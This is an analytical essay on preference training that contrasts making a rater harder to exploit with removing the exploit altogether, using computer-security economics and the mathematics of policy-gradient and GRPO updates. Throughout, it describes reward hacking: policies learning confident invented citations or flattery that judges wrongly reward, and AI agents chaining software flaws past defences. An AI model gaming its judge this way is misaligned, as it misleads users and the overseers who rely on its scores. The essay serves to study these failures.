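# Raising the Cost of Exploiting a Rater versus Removing the Exploit in Preference Training

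## Two kinds of defence, and how they apply to raters

Preference training adjusts an AI model so that it produces more of the outputs that a judge prefers. The judge may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a general-purpose language model that acts as a grader. Chatbot companies rely on this method for qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as helpfulness. A known weakness is that an output can win the judge's approval without deserving it, and training then makes such outputs more common. A natural response is to improve the judge, for instance by giving human raters more time, more instruction, or another model's written critique of the answer.

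Computer security has long distinguished defences that make an attack harder from those that make it impossible. A better rater seems to be the first kind, but added difficulty may not deter a training process the way it deters a human attacker.

### How preference training works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over outputs for any given prompt. Some answers are likely, others are rare, and most possible strings of text have almost no chance of appearing. Training changes these probabilities. Sampling from the policy means drawing an answer according to them, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

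OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which developers give the model a prompt, collect its responses, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust behaviour according to a numerical reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps and takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022.

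The InstructGPT team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. They hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and had them write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Next the contractors ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a *reward model* to these comparisons: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If r stands for that number, then

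P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by a point, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 73 per cent. Reward models of this design predicted the choices of raters outside their training data only about 70 per cent of the time, though the raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

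People took no part in the last stage. The policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training took 500 steps of 512 answers each, or 256,000 answers in all. The training objective also included a *KL penalty*, a term that penalised moving the policy's output distribution away from its starting point, to keep the policy from optimising the reward model's score too far.

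Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and some replace the human rater with a language model. Many also train against automatic checks for code and mathematics. In the 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence called post-training, and he describes the RLHF reward as at best a proxy for what developers want.

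### What counts as an exploit

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating, and we sample two answers from the policy. The first explains that the rule depends on where she lives and tells her what to look up. The second states without qualification that she may, and cites a numbered section of a housing act that does not exist. A rater with only two minutes does not look up the act, and prefers the second answer because it sounds more expert than the first, which seems evasive.

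An *exploit* is a kind of output that the judge rewards but the designers don't want. The confident wrong answer is an exploit of that rater. It turned up by chance, not through any attempt to deceive, and the rater made an ordinary mistake. The update then made flat assertion and invented citations more likely on this prompt, and probably on others like it. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a speculative essay, rejects the word "hacking", arguing that the model is doing exactly what its training rewards and that the fault lies in the reward.

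*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three things that the tenant's case combines: whether an output is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score it receives in training. The paper notes that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or verbose, and that a reward model fitted to such approvals has the same weakness. More careful rating can bring approval closer to correctness. It does much less about outputs that raters would immediately reject but the reward model scores highly, because that error arises after the raters have finished.

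OpenAI had a version of the problem in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the flattery worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

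### The work factor

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight principles for controlling who could use or change information stored on a computer shared by many people. They added two from traditional physical security, but warned that these "apply only imperfectly to computer systems". One of the two is the *work factor*, the cost of circumventing a mechanism, which the designer compares with a potential attacker's resources.

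Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types guesses at a terminal, one every five seconds, needs 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder allow that one might consider four letters adequate against such a person. A large computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second, and against that attacker they call the password "a minor barrier". Only the time per guess differs between the two cases. A longer password restores some of the protection, since eight letters give about 209 billion possibilities, which would take the same computer 58 hours. Such defences can be good ones, but their strength always depends on the attacker's speed and budget.

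Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a defence whose strength does not depend on the attacker's resources. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address a running program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against those limits, and only a privileged supervisor program can change them. A program that requests another program's data is therefore refused, however many times it tries.

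They doubted the work factor because of mechanisms like the register. Where systematic attack is logically impossible, an intruder has to wait for a hardware failure or search for an implementation error, and they warned that it is very hard to estimate reliably how long either will take. A designer therefore can't plan around the date an intruder finds a bug the way one can plan around 456,976 guesses. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, adds that work factors for different types of vulnerability often cannot be compared directly, even when both attacks proceed by trial and error.

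To show that all unauthorised use of a system is impossible, a designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that focusing closely on mechanisms that logically cannot be defeated may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

### Better raters as a higher work factor

In preference training, *raising the cost* of an exploit means making it harder to find or less often rewarded, though some version of it still works. *Removing* the exploit means changing the judge or the setting so that no version of it earns reward.

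A rater with ten minutes to check an answer to the tenant's question will look up the housing act more often than a rater with two, so the invented section will fail more often, which raises the cost of the exploit. Software could instead look up every citation in the official text and give no reward to any answer that cites a section it cannot find. If the software works, invented sections stop earning reward, however many the policy produces. An answer that cites a real section but misreports its contents can still earn reward. Whether a developer has removed an exploit therefore depends on whether the exploit is defined narrowly, as inventing sections, or broadly, as misstating the law.

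Both defences can operate in the same training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming tasks in which tests decide whether a submitted patch works. The developers ran the tests in a separate environment, so a policy could not directly carry changes to its own environment into the grader. They also deleted project history that could have exposed the reference solution. These measures remove particular exploits, provided the separation and deletion are complete. A model-based judge also examined the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. The judge raises the cost of hacking rather than removing the exploit, because a hack it fails to recognise keeps its reward.

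Developers and researchers can strengthen a human rater in three main ways. First, they can provide model-written critiques that point the rater to suspected errors. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) cites CriticGPT, a critic model whose training used errors that people had identified in code. Second, they can train raters in what to look for. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining among the common remedies when ratings fall below a quality threshold. Third, they can give raters more time to check claims they would otherwise take on trust, since checking is slow. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), participants took 123.0 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion about a program and 97.1 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

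All three look like cost-raising because they reduce how often a rater approves a bad answer, but seldom to zero. If critiques cut a rater's approval of invented citations from 40% to 5%, the 5% still earn reward, and they are likely to be the ones the rater finds hardest to tell from real citations. Some narrow errors are exceptions. A rater who correctly recomputes every sum in every answer has removed the exploit of bad arithmetic, at least until the sums become too long to recompute.

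A high catch rate can also mislead. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that guard against accidents. They wrote that careful design can make an accidental slip as unlikely as the designer wants, but that it would be unwise to rely on such features against a systematic attack. A rater who catches 95 per cent of a policy's errors before training has a good record against accidents. Training may then make the remaining errors systematic, because each time the rater rewards an error, the policy becomes more likely to repeat it.

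### Who pays, and who could stop

A work factor deters a thief because the thief both has to do the work and decides whether to continue. The thief at the terminal gives up once he decides that one file isn't worth 26 days of typing. Whether this reasoning applies to preference training depends on who or what does the extra work of an exploit there, and whether they have any reason to stop.

Much of the extra work of better rating falls on the defender. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. InstructGPT's policy produced 256,000 answers in training, and at that pace people would need almost 15,000 hours to compare them in pairs. Most developers use a reward model to score answers because human rating takes so much work. This recreates the two attackers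 in the password example, because people rate at the speed of someone typing at a terminal, while a reward model scores the policy's attempts at machine speed.

Each sample also uses computer time, but the developer pays for it, and an exploit costs the same as an honest answer of the same length. The reward for a successful exploit is not reduced for earlier failures. The KL penalty does reduce the training objective, but it depends on the model's distance from its starting point, not on how many attempts it took to get there. The training loop also has no equivalent of giving up, because the run continues until the developer ends it.

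*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, compares training methods by a system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper models used in its training. It rates the ability as medium for both reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and imitation of examples, but the incentive as high for reinforcement learning and low for imitation. On this view, the danger comes less from what the system can do than from a training signal that rewards successful exploits.

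*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that learned reward models and monitors will catch a lot of obvious cheating, but that they only raise the "activation energy" of reaching a solution that scores better than the intended one. It expects developers who patch leaks by hand to lose eventually to growing optimisation power, but adds that this limit may be very far away and that better-designed systems could achieve a great deal before then.

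The concession deserves to be taken seriously because a failed exploit gets a low score in training, which makes the next attempt less likely. A stricter rater can therefore protect a policy even though nobody is deciding whether an attempt is worth the effort. This works only if the exploit is so rare that the policy never samples it during the run, or if the rater rejects it so often that training makes it rarer still.

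## What computer security has learned from raising attackers' costs

Defenders of computer systems have been making attacks more expensive for decades, and their experience gives some idea of when that is enough. Most of the evidence is observational. Companies count the flaws they find and the frauds they suffer, but nobody assigns defences to systems at random, and some successful attacks go unnoticed. Until recently the attackers were people, so the outcomes depended as much on their reasons for giving up as on the strength of the defences.

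### Why cost deters people

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. For someone who cares only about the average outcome in money, the rule is that punishment deters an offence when

p × f > g,

where p is the chance of punishment, f is what the punishment costs the offender, and g is the gain. If a fraud brings in £1,000 and one fraudster in ten pays a fine, the fine must exceed £10,000 to deter. If one in five pays, anything above £5,000 will do. Severity can therefore make up for a low chance of getting caught.

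*Information Security Economics* cites a 1997 analysis by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a system for preventing car theft. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, thefts fell steeply because dealing in stolen cars had become too hazardous to be profitable, even though thieves could still steal them.

The effort an attack requires deters attackers in the same way as punishment. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although most have some weakness that an attacker could use. They argue that a large-scale attack must be profitable on average, which is harder than profiting in one favourable case. An attacker may occasionally get into a bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

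Herley (2014) writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that for an attack to be profitable, its average gain, counting failures, must exceed its cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even, he must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Turning access into money is also difficult. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

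Most known software flaws seem to go unused too. Geer (2019) cites data on 199,311 very serious vulnerabilities, of which 5.8 per cent had a known working attack or a demonstration that one was possible. The true share is probably higher, since attackers keep some of their tools secret.

Raising the cost of one kind of attack can also send attackers elsewhere. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the physical card rose sharply. Herley's argument also depends on attacks costing something, which matters for preference training. If an attack is free, the inequality no longer rules it out, and the defender can't safely neglect any weakness. He thought no criminal attack is quite free, because free attacks would hit every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is.

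### One flaw against all of them

The case against relying on cost is that the attacker and the defender are looking for different things. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, can do ten million.

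With a million bugs to find, testing turns up about one bug per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000, which gives him a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but this is an arithmetical error. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's ten million hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total. Brian would need 100 million hours to match Anderson's figures.

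The correction strengthens Anderson's argument. He expected Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years. On the corrected figures, Brian has about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of finding any particular bug within ten years, and by then Paddy has found about ten. Brian would need 69 years for an even chance of finding Paddy's first bug. He does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still loses, because Paddy can use any bug and Brian has to find that same one.

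Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. Paddy would then need a hundred times the effort, but he could recruit volunteers and would still need far less than Brian. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs. If half the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a common memory-handling error, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Third, the designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that commercial software companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

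The example depends on a large stock of flaws that different testers find at random, and it leaves out Paddy's fear of arrest. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the common saying that an attacker needs only one flaw, since it implies that every large system is simply insecure. He says skilled defenders think more like economists. That reply is fair when attackers have to make a living, but it is weaker for Paddy, who wants one particular list of informers and is willing to spend years on it.

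### Where cost alone is enough

Each hour of Brian's testing helps him very little. Encryption gives a defender much more protection for the effort. An attacker who has to guess a secret key of n bits has 2^n possibilities to try, so one more bit doubles the attacker's work while adding little to the work of the people who hold the key. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 56-bit key takes 20 hours, while trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^19 years. If someone builds a machine a million times faster, 20 extra bits cancel the advantage.

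This defence still relies on cost, because a guess could in principle be right the first time. It works because the gap between the attacker's and defender's costs grows exponentially, so designers can put an attack beyond any realistic budget.

*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* estimates that a password is probably safe from guessing through a login page if it can survive a million guesses. Against someone who can guess offline, it must survive about 10^14. Strengthening a password past the first threshold but not the second is wasted effort, because it protects against neither attacker any better than before. Making an attack harder may therefore achieve nothing until the attack is beyond the means of the next, more capable attacker.

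### Hindering attacks and removing a class of flaw

Many of the worst software flaws are failures of *memory safety*, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, for instance beyond the end of a list. Software companies can leave such flaws in place and make them harder to exploit, which security engineers call mitigation. They can also write programs in a language whose rules prevent these errors. Google has done this in Android, its phone operating system, by writing new code in Rust instead of C and C++.

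Android's annual count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google (2025) reported in November that these vulnerabilities made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, and that they were about 1,000 times less common in Rust than in Android's C and C++, relative to the amount of code. Removing the flaws did not slow developers down, as they withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them.

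The comparison is not controlled, since Google's engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust and those parts may differ in other ways, but a thousandfold difference is hard to attribute to that alone. Rust's protection also has gaps, because programmers can switch off its checks in marked sections of code. *Rust in Android*, Google's account of the programme, describes one memory-safety flaw that engineers caught in Rust code shortly before release. More than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities are now of other kinds, which a memory-safe language may do nothing to prevent.

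### Attackers with AI assistance

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests by Anthropic's own researchers in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

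Carlini and colleagues concluded that some protections make an attack tedious but not impossible, and that a model works through tedious steps quickly. Defences that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may therefore become considerably weaker. They named two techniques they expected to remain important. W^X stops a program from running code out of memory it can also write to. KASLR places the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random location in memory so that attackers don't know where it is.

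KASLR is an odd example of a hard barrier, since it protects only while the kernel's location in memory stays secret. In the same tests, Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws at a time to produce nearly a dozen working attacks on the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. At least one of these got past KASLR. The model also found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans yielded no working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. Friction therefore failed against local attacks but held against remote ones. In cryptography libraries, the model found programming mistakes that could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages regardless of key length.

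In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of standard defences more directly. They collected 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. An AI agent received a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran unauthorised code. They first ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

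| Model | Successes with defences off (of 898) | Successes again with defences on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |

Four weaker models succeeded 38 times in total with the defences off and never with them on. Across all seven models, the defences prevented about four in five successes, so they were worth having. But more capable models kept a larger share of their successes, as one would expect if stronger attackers need less effort to overcome an obstacle.

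The counts with defences on are probably too low, because the researchers retried only the tasks that had succeeded the first time, and some of those attacks would have failed on a second try even if nothing had changed. Raising the time limit from two hours to six also gave Mythos Preview more successes, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. On the other hand, the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves, and the tests ran without the usual safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack.

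The agents did not always use the flaw they were given. Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access in 226 tasks, using a different flaw in 69 of them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 210, using a different flaw in 90. This is another case of Anderson's problem, in which blocking one flaw does not protect a system if an attacker can use another one nearby.

Difficult attacks also tend to become easier over time. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, reducing the expertise needed for such attacks.

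An especially ambitious attempt to raise attackers' costs was first publicly defeated that same month. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes a defence of the same name, MIE, which took five years to build. The hardware gives each allocated piece of memory a secret tag and blocks any request that carries the wrong one. Apple's stated aim was to make spyware that relies on memory flaws immensely more expensive to develop and maintain, and it did not promise perfect security. Its own attack team tried to adapt real attacks from earlier years to work against MIE, substituting new flaws where necessary, but could not restore any of them.

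In May 2026 the security company Calif announced what it believed was the first successful public attack on the macOS kernel on a computer protected by MIE. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working attack by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped identify the flaws, which were of familiar types, and assisted throughout the work. Calif thought the model would have struggled to get past MIE on its own, and said that this step drew on human expertise.

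The attack does not refute Apple's claims. It ran on a Mac and started from an existing user account, whereas Apple was mainly concerned with spyware that breaks into iPhones. Calif also did not estimate how long its experts would have needed without the model. But six days is a short time for such a defence to hold once someone has found suitable flaws, and Apple designed it before attackers had this kind of help from models.

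### What carries over to a trained policy

These AI agents resemble human attackers in some respects. Someone gives them a target and a time limit, and they can give up, which a policy in training cannot do. Two of the weaker models in ExploitGym often gave up after deciding that a flaw was unusable.

A human attacker has a budget, but a policy is the exceptional case in Herley's inequality of an attacker with no costs, so only the number of samples limits it. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers, which is nearly enough to try all 262,144 possible 18-bit keys but far too few to try every 128-bit key. A policy would almost certainly never discover an exploit as rare as a correct guess at a 128-bit key, so protection that relies on a very large number of possibilities does carry over to preference training.

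Improving a rater seldom adds as much protection as lengthening an encryption key. Cutting approval of invented citations from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, halves it three times, which is equivalent to adding three bits to a key. Each further halving will probably take more of the rater's time than the last, while adding another bit to a key takes almost no extra work. A wrong key also gives the attacker no hint of the right one, whereas a reward model can score a fairly convincing invented citation above a clumsy one, so training can gradually improve the exploit.

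A human attacker also has other targets, which is why most internet users escape. A judge doesn't have this protection, because it scores every answer the policy produces. And an exploit that works on one prompt may work on thousands of others, unlike guessing that one user's password is the name of their dog. Herley thought everyone had to defend against attacks that spread this easily. The policy does have alternatives within the task, including an honest answer. If the judge becomes strict enough that honest answers score higher on average, training will favour them. It may also favour a different exploit, much as fraud moved from British shops to foreign cash machines.

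Finally, human attackers can fear a punishment they have never received, which is why Becker's rule lets a severe punishment make up for a small chance of capture. A training update, however, reflects only the scores that the judge actually gave. If a judge catches an exploit once in a million times and then imposes an enormous penalty, there is a 77 per cent chance that it catches none in 256,000 attempts, in which case the size of the penalty has no effect on training.

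## What a policy trained by gradients pays for searching

The rule that turns a judge's scores into changes in the policy has no term for effort. Making the judge harder to exploit can therefore protect the policy only through the number of samples, the rewards that other answers earn, or the KL penalty.

### What a failed attempt does

RLHF usually relies on *policy-gradient* algorithms, whose update Lambert writes in essentially this form:

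Δθ ∝ (R − b) × ∇θ log π(y | x).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and R is the judge's reward for that answer. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ, and ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction to move them to make y more likely. The *baseline* b is usually the average reward of comparable answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference.

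If the judge gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and the developer sets b to zero, a rejected exploit contributes nothing to the gradient. If the judge rejects every answer in a batch, the policy remains as likely to try the exploit as before. Developers normally subtract a baseline because it makes the updates less erratic, but Lambert shows that the average update stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. A rejected exploit becomes less likely only when other answers are accepted. Probabilities must add up to one, so making accepted answers more likely makes the others less likely.

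The update imposes no other penalty for failure, and the developer pays for the computing. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Each of their main runs drew 76,800 answers, and the runs took 4.8 hours on average on a single graphics processor, or about a quarter of a second per answer. In these runs, the developer's computing bill was lower when the model exploited the judge. Runs in which an exploit took over lasted 2.7 hours, against 5.5 to 7 hours for the others, because the exploits were short strings such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct.

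### Finding an exploit

If a policy produces a certain exploit with probability p each time, the chance of at least one attempt in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In a run of 76,800 samples, an exploit that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each sample is practically certain to appear at least once. At one in 100,000 the chance is 54 per cent, at one in a million 7 per cent, and at one in a billion less than a hundredth of a per cent. The exploit is rewarded only if the judge also accepts it. If it appears in each of N samples with probability p and the judge accepts it at a rate a, the chance of at least one rewarded attempt is 1 − (1 − pa)^N.

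In principle, a policy can produce almost any exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a standard language model gives every permitted finite string some positive probability, but that a behaviour can still be too unlikely to appear in practice within a given number of samples. The same limit applies to good answers, because training cannot reinforce a correct solution that the policy never produces.

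*Exposure* combines these quantities:

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is now the number of samples per training step. It is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 samples, an attempt rate of 1 per cent and an acceptance rate of 60 per cent, exposure is about 1.5. A better rater lowers a, while a larger training run raises the total number of samples and leaves the judge as it was.

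How long an exploit takes to spread also depends on how common it is at the start. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a few kinds of answer to one prompt, with a single adjustable number for each kind. Applied to an exploit, and leaving out scaling factors, their equation has the exploit's probability change at each step in proportion to

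[p(1 − p)]² × (a − h),

where h is the rate at which the judge accepts all the other answers. The probability p enters twice. A rare exploit seldom turns up in a sample, so it seldom affects the update, and when it does, the same adjustment adds less to a small probability than to a moderate one. An exploit that starts ten times rarer therefore takes roughly ten times as long to take over. Lyu and colleagues found about this relation in an experiment that varied exposure deliberately.

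Unlike this simplified policy, a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so a reward on one prompt can make the exploit more likely on others. Rad and colleagues also analysed a version with a KL penalty on each step, in which growth depends on p rather than p², so making an exploit ten times rarer adds a fixed delay instead of multiplying the time by ten. In both versions, rarity only delays the exploit, and the policy avoids it only if training ends first.

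### When reward makes an exploit more common

Finding an exploit is not enough for it to spread. Let q stand for baseline acceptance, the rate at which the judge accepts the policy's answers overall, and use it as the baseline b. An accepted exploit then scores 1 − q above the baseline, and a rejected one scores q below it. The average over many attempts is

a(1 − q) − (1 − a)q = a − q.

An exploit therefore becomes more common only while the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. The table starts with an exploit that easily meets this condition, then changes one or two of the numbers. The net push is the number of attempts per step multiplied by a − q.

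| Case (256 samples per step) | Attempt rate | Acceptance | Baseline acceptance | Exposure per step | Net push per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 60% | 20% | 1.54 | +1.02 |
| Ten times rarer | 0.1% | 60% | 20% | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Stricter judge | 1% | 25% | 20% | 0.64 | +0.13 |
| Stricter still | 1% | 15% | 20% | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Exploit removed | 1% | 0% | 20% | 0 | −0.51 |
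| 15% acceptance, harder tasks | 1% | 15% | 10% | 0.38 | +0.13 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer delays its reinforcement. The reinforcement is a tenth as strong at first, but it recovers as the exploit spreads, and once the attempt rate is back at 1 per cent the policy is where it would have started. Cutting the exploit's acceptance rate to 25 per cent weakens the reinforcement by a similar amount, and this effect lasts. If the policy also gets better at the task and baseline acceptance rises above 25 per cent, the exploit begins to decline, whereas an exploit with 60 per cent acceptance keeps growing until the baseline has tripled.

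At 15 per cent acceptance, the trend reverses and training makes the exploit rarer. The judge still rewards about two exploits every five steps, but the rejections outweigh those rewards. The strongest argument for better raters is that they don't have to be perfect. A rater who approves 5 per cent of invented citations is good enough if they approve honest answers more often. But the decline slows as the exploit gets rarer, because the policy produces fewer attempts for the judge to reject, so some attempts are likely to remain when training ends.

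An acceptance rate of zero is the only one that stops training from reinforcing the exploit at every baseline. The last row of the table has the same judge and the same exploit as the 15 per cent case, but the tasks are harder, so the judge accepts only 10 per cent of the policy's answers. The exploit again does better than average, so training makes it more common. A developer who moves a policy on to harder problems can therefore undo the protection without changing the judge. In practice the judge may well accept the exploit more often too, since answers to harder problems are usually harder to check.

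Stricter rating can also fail to slow an exploit if raters become more suspicious of every answer. Suppose extra instruction lowers their acceptance rate for exploits from 25 to 15 per cent, but also lowers their acceptance rate for all answers from 20 to 10 per cent. The gap between the two rates is still five points, so the exploit grows as before. To slow it, raters have to get better at telling exploits from other answers.

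Rad and colleagues measure a judge's reliability with Youden's index J, a statistic from medical testing: the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In their model, a judge's errors only slow learning down if J is above zero. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge but ends up equally accurate. If J is below zero, the policy learns to give incorrect answers. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter language model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

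This result is reassuring about careless judges but less informative about exploits. Rad and colleagues gave all incorrect answers the same chance of acceptance, whereas an exploit is a kind of bad answer that the judge accepts unusually often. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.8, but it could still accept one particular kind of incorrect answer 95 per cent of the time. Training would then favour that kind even over correct answers. An exploit that the same judge accepts 25 per cent of the time is less dangerous. If the policy solves one problem in ten, the judge accepts about 18 per cent of its answers overall, so the exploit becomes more common at first, but correct answers increase faster and will normally overtake it. On problems the policy can't solve at all, there are no correct answers to overtake the exploit.

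### Failure is cheapest on hard tasks

Many developers now use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the *group-normalised advantage*, which takes the place of R − b in the update. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as

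√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64. Those values of q are close to the more vulnerable judges' acceptance rates on hard and easy problems, respectively, early in training. The same accepted exploit therefore counts for 2.7 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The formula for a rejected answer is −√(7q / 8(1 − q)), which gives −0.47 at q = 0.2 and −1.25 at q = 0.64. On the hard problem one success offsets four failures, while on the easy one a failure outweighs a success. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the same pattern for large groups, where the factor of 7/8 disappears. With the normalisation, an exploit still breaks even at a = q, but the reinforcement is stronger where honest success is rare.

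Failures have no effect on the policy when the judge rejects all eight answers in a group, because each answer's reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. This happens to one group in six at an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, and to two groups in three at 5 per cent. A policy working on very hard problems can therefore fail repeatedly without any change in its chance of trying the same thing again. When the judge finally accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47.

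Mroueh also proved that repeated rounds of GRPO raise a policy's probability of success above its starting value. Success in the proof means an answer with a reward of 1, so the guarantee also covers any exploit the judge accepts.

### Ratings in pairs

Raters often compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. The formula that the InstructGPT team fitted to such comparisons is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Solved for the difference in reward between an exploit and an honest answer, it reads

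r(exploit) − r(honest) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the exploit. If they prefer it 60 per cent of the time, the gap is +0.41, and if they prefer it 40 per cent of the time, it is −0.41. The sign changes at one half.

A reward model that has learned these preferences correctly never passes on the mistakes of individual raters. If 40 per cent of raters prefer the answer with the invented housing act, a policy that received their separate verdicts would get a reward for it two times in five. The reward model always scores that answer below the honest one. Averaging the preferences of many fallible raters can therefore produce much more consistent scores than any one of them would give.

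It also means that the size of an improvement in rating doesn't determine its effect. Suppose critiques reduce the preference for an exploit from 95 to 60 per cent. The gap falls from 2.94 to 0.41, but training still favours the exploit. A smaller improvement, from 55 to 45 per cent, makes training favour the alternative. Developers who report only how many more errors their raters catch leave out whether the preference for the exploit fell below 50 per cent.

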